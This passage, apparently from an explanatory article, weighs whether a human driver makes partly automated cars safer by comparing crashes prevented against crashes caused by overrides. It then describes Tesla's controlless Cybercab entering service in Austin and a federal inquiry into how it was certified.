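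A driver is worth keeping if she prevents more crashes than she causes:

errors by the car × share she corrects > crashes she causes by overriding it

If the car makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and the driver corrects 90% of them, she prevents nine crashes. Removing her would make the car safer only if her overrides caused more than nine crashes over the same distance. If the car makes only one such error per ten million miles and she corrects half, she prevents one crash every 20 million miles, and a single mistake like the one in Texas would cancel that out. Removing the driver from today's Level 2 cars would therefore be reckless, while adding one to a very good driverless car could make it more dangerous. To find out whether a driver makes a particular car safer, its maker has to count harmful overrides as carefully as helpful ones.

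Tesla has already built a car that passengers can't drive. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how the company had certified that the car met federal safety standards. One issue is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some of those standards don't apply to a car without controls. Passengers can't floor the accelerator, but they also can't steer around a motorcyclist they can see and the sensors have missed.
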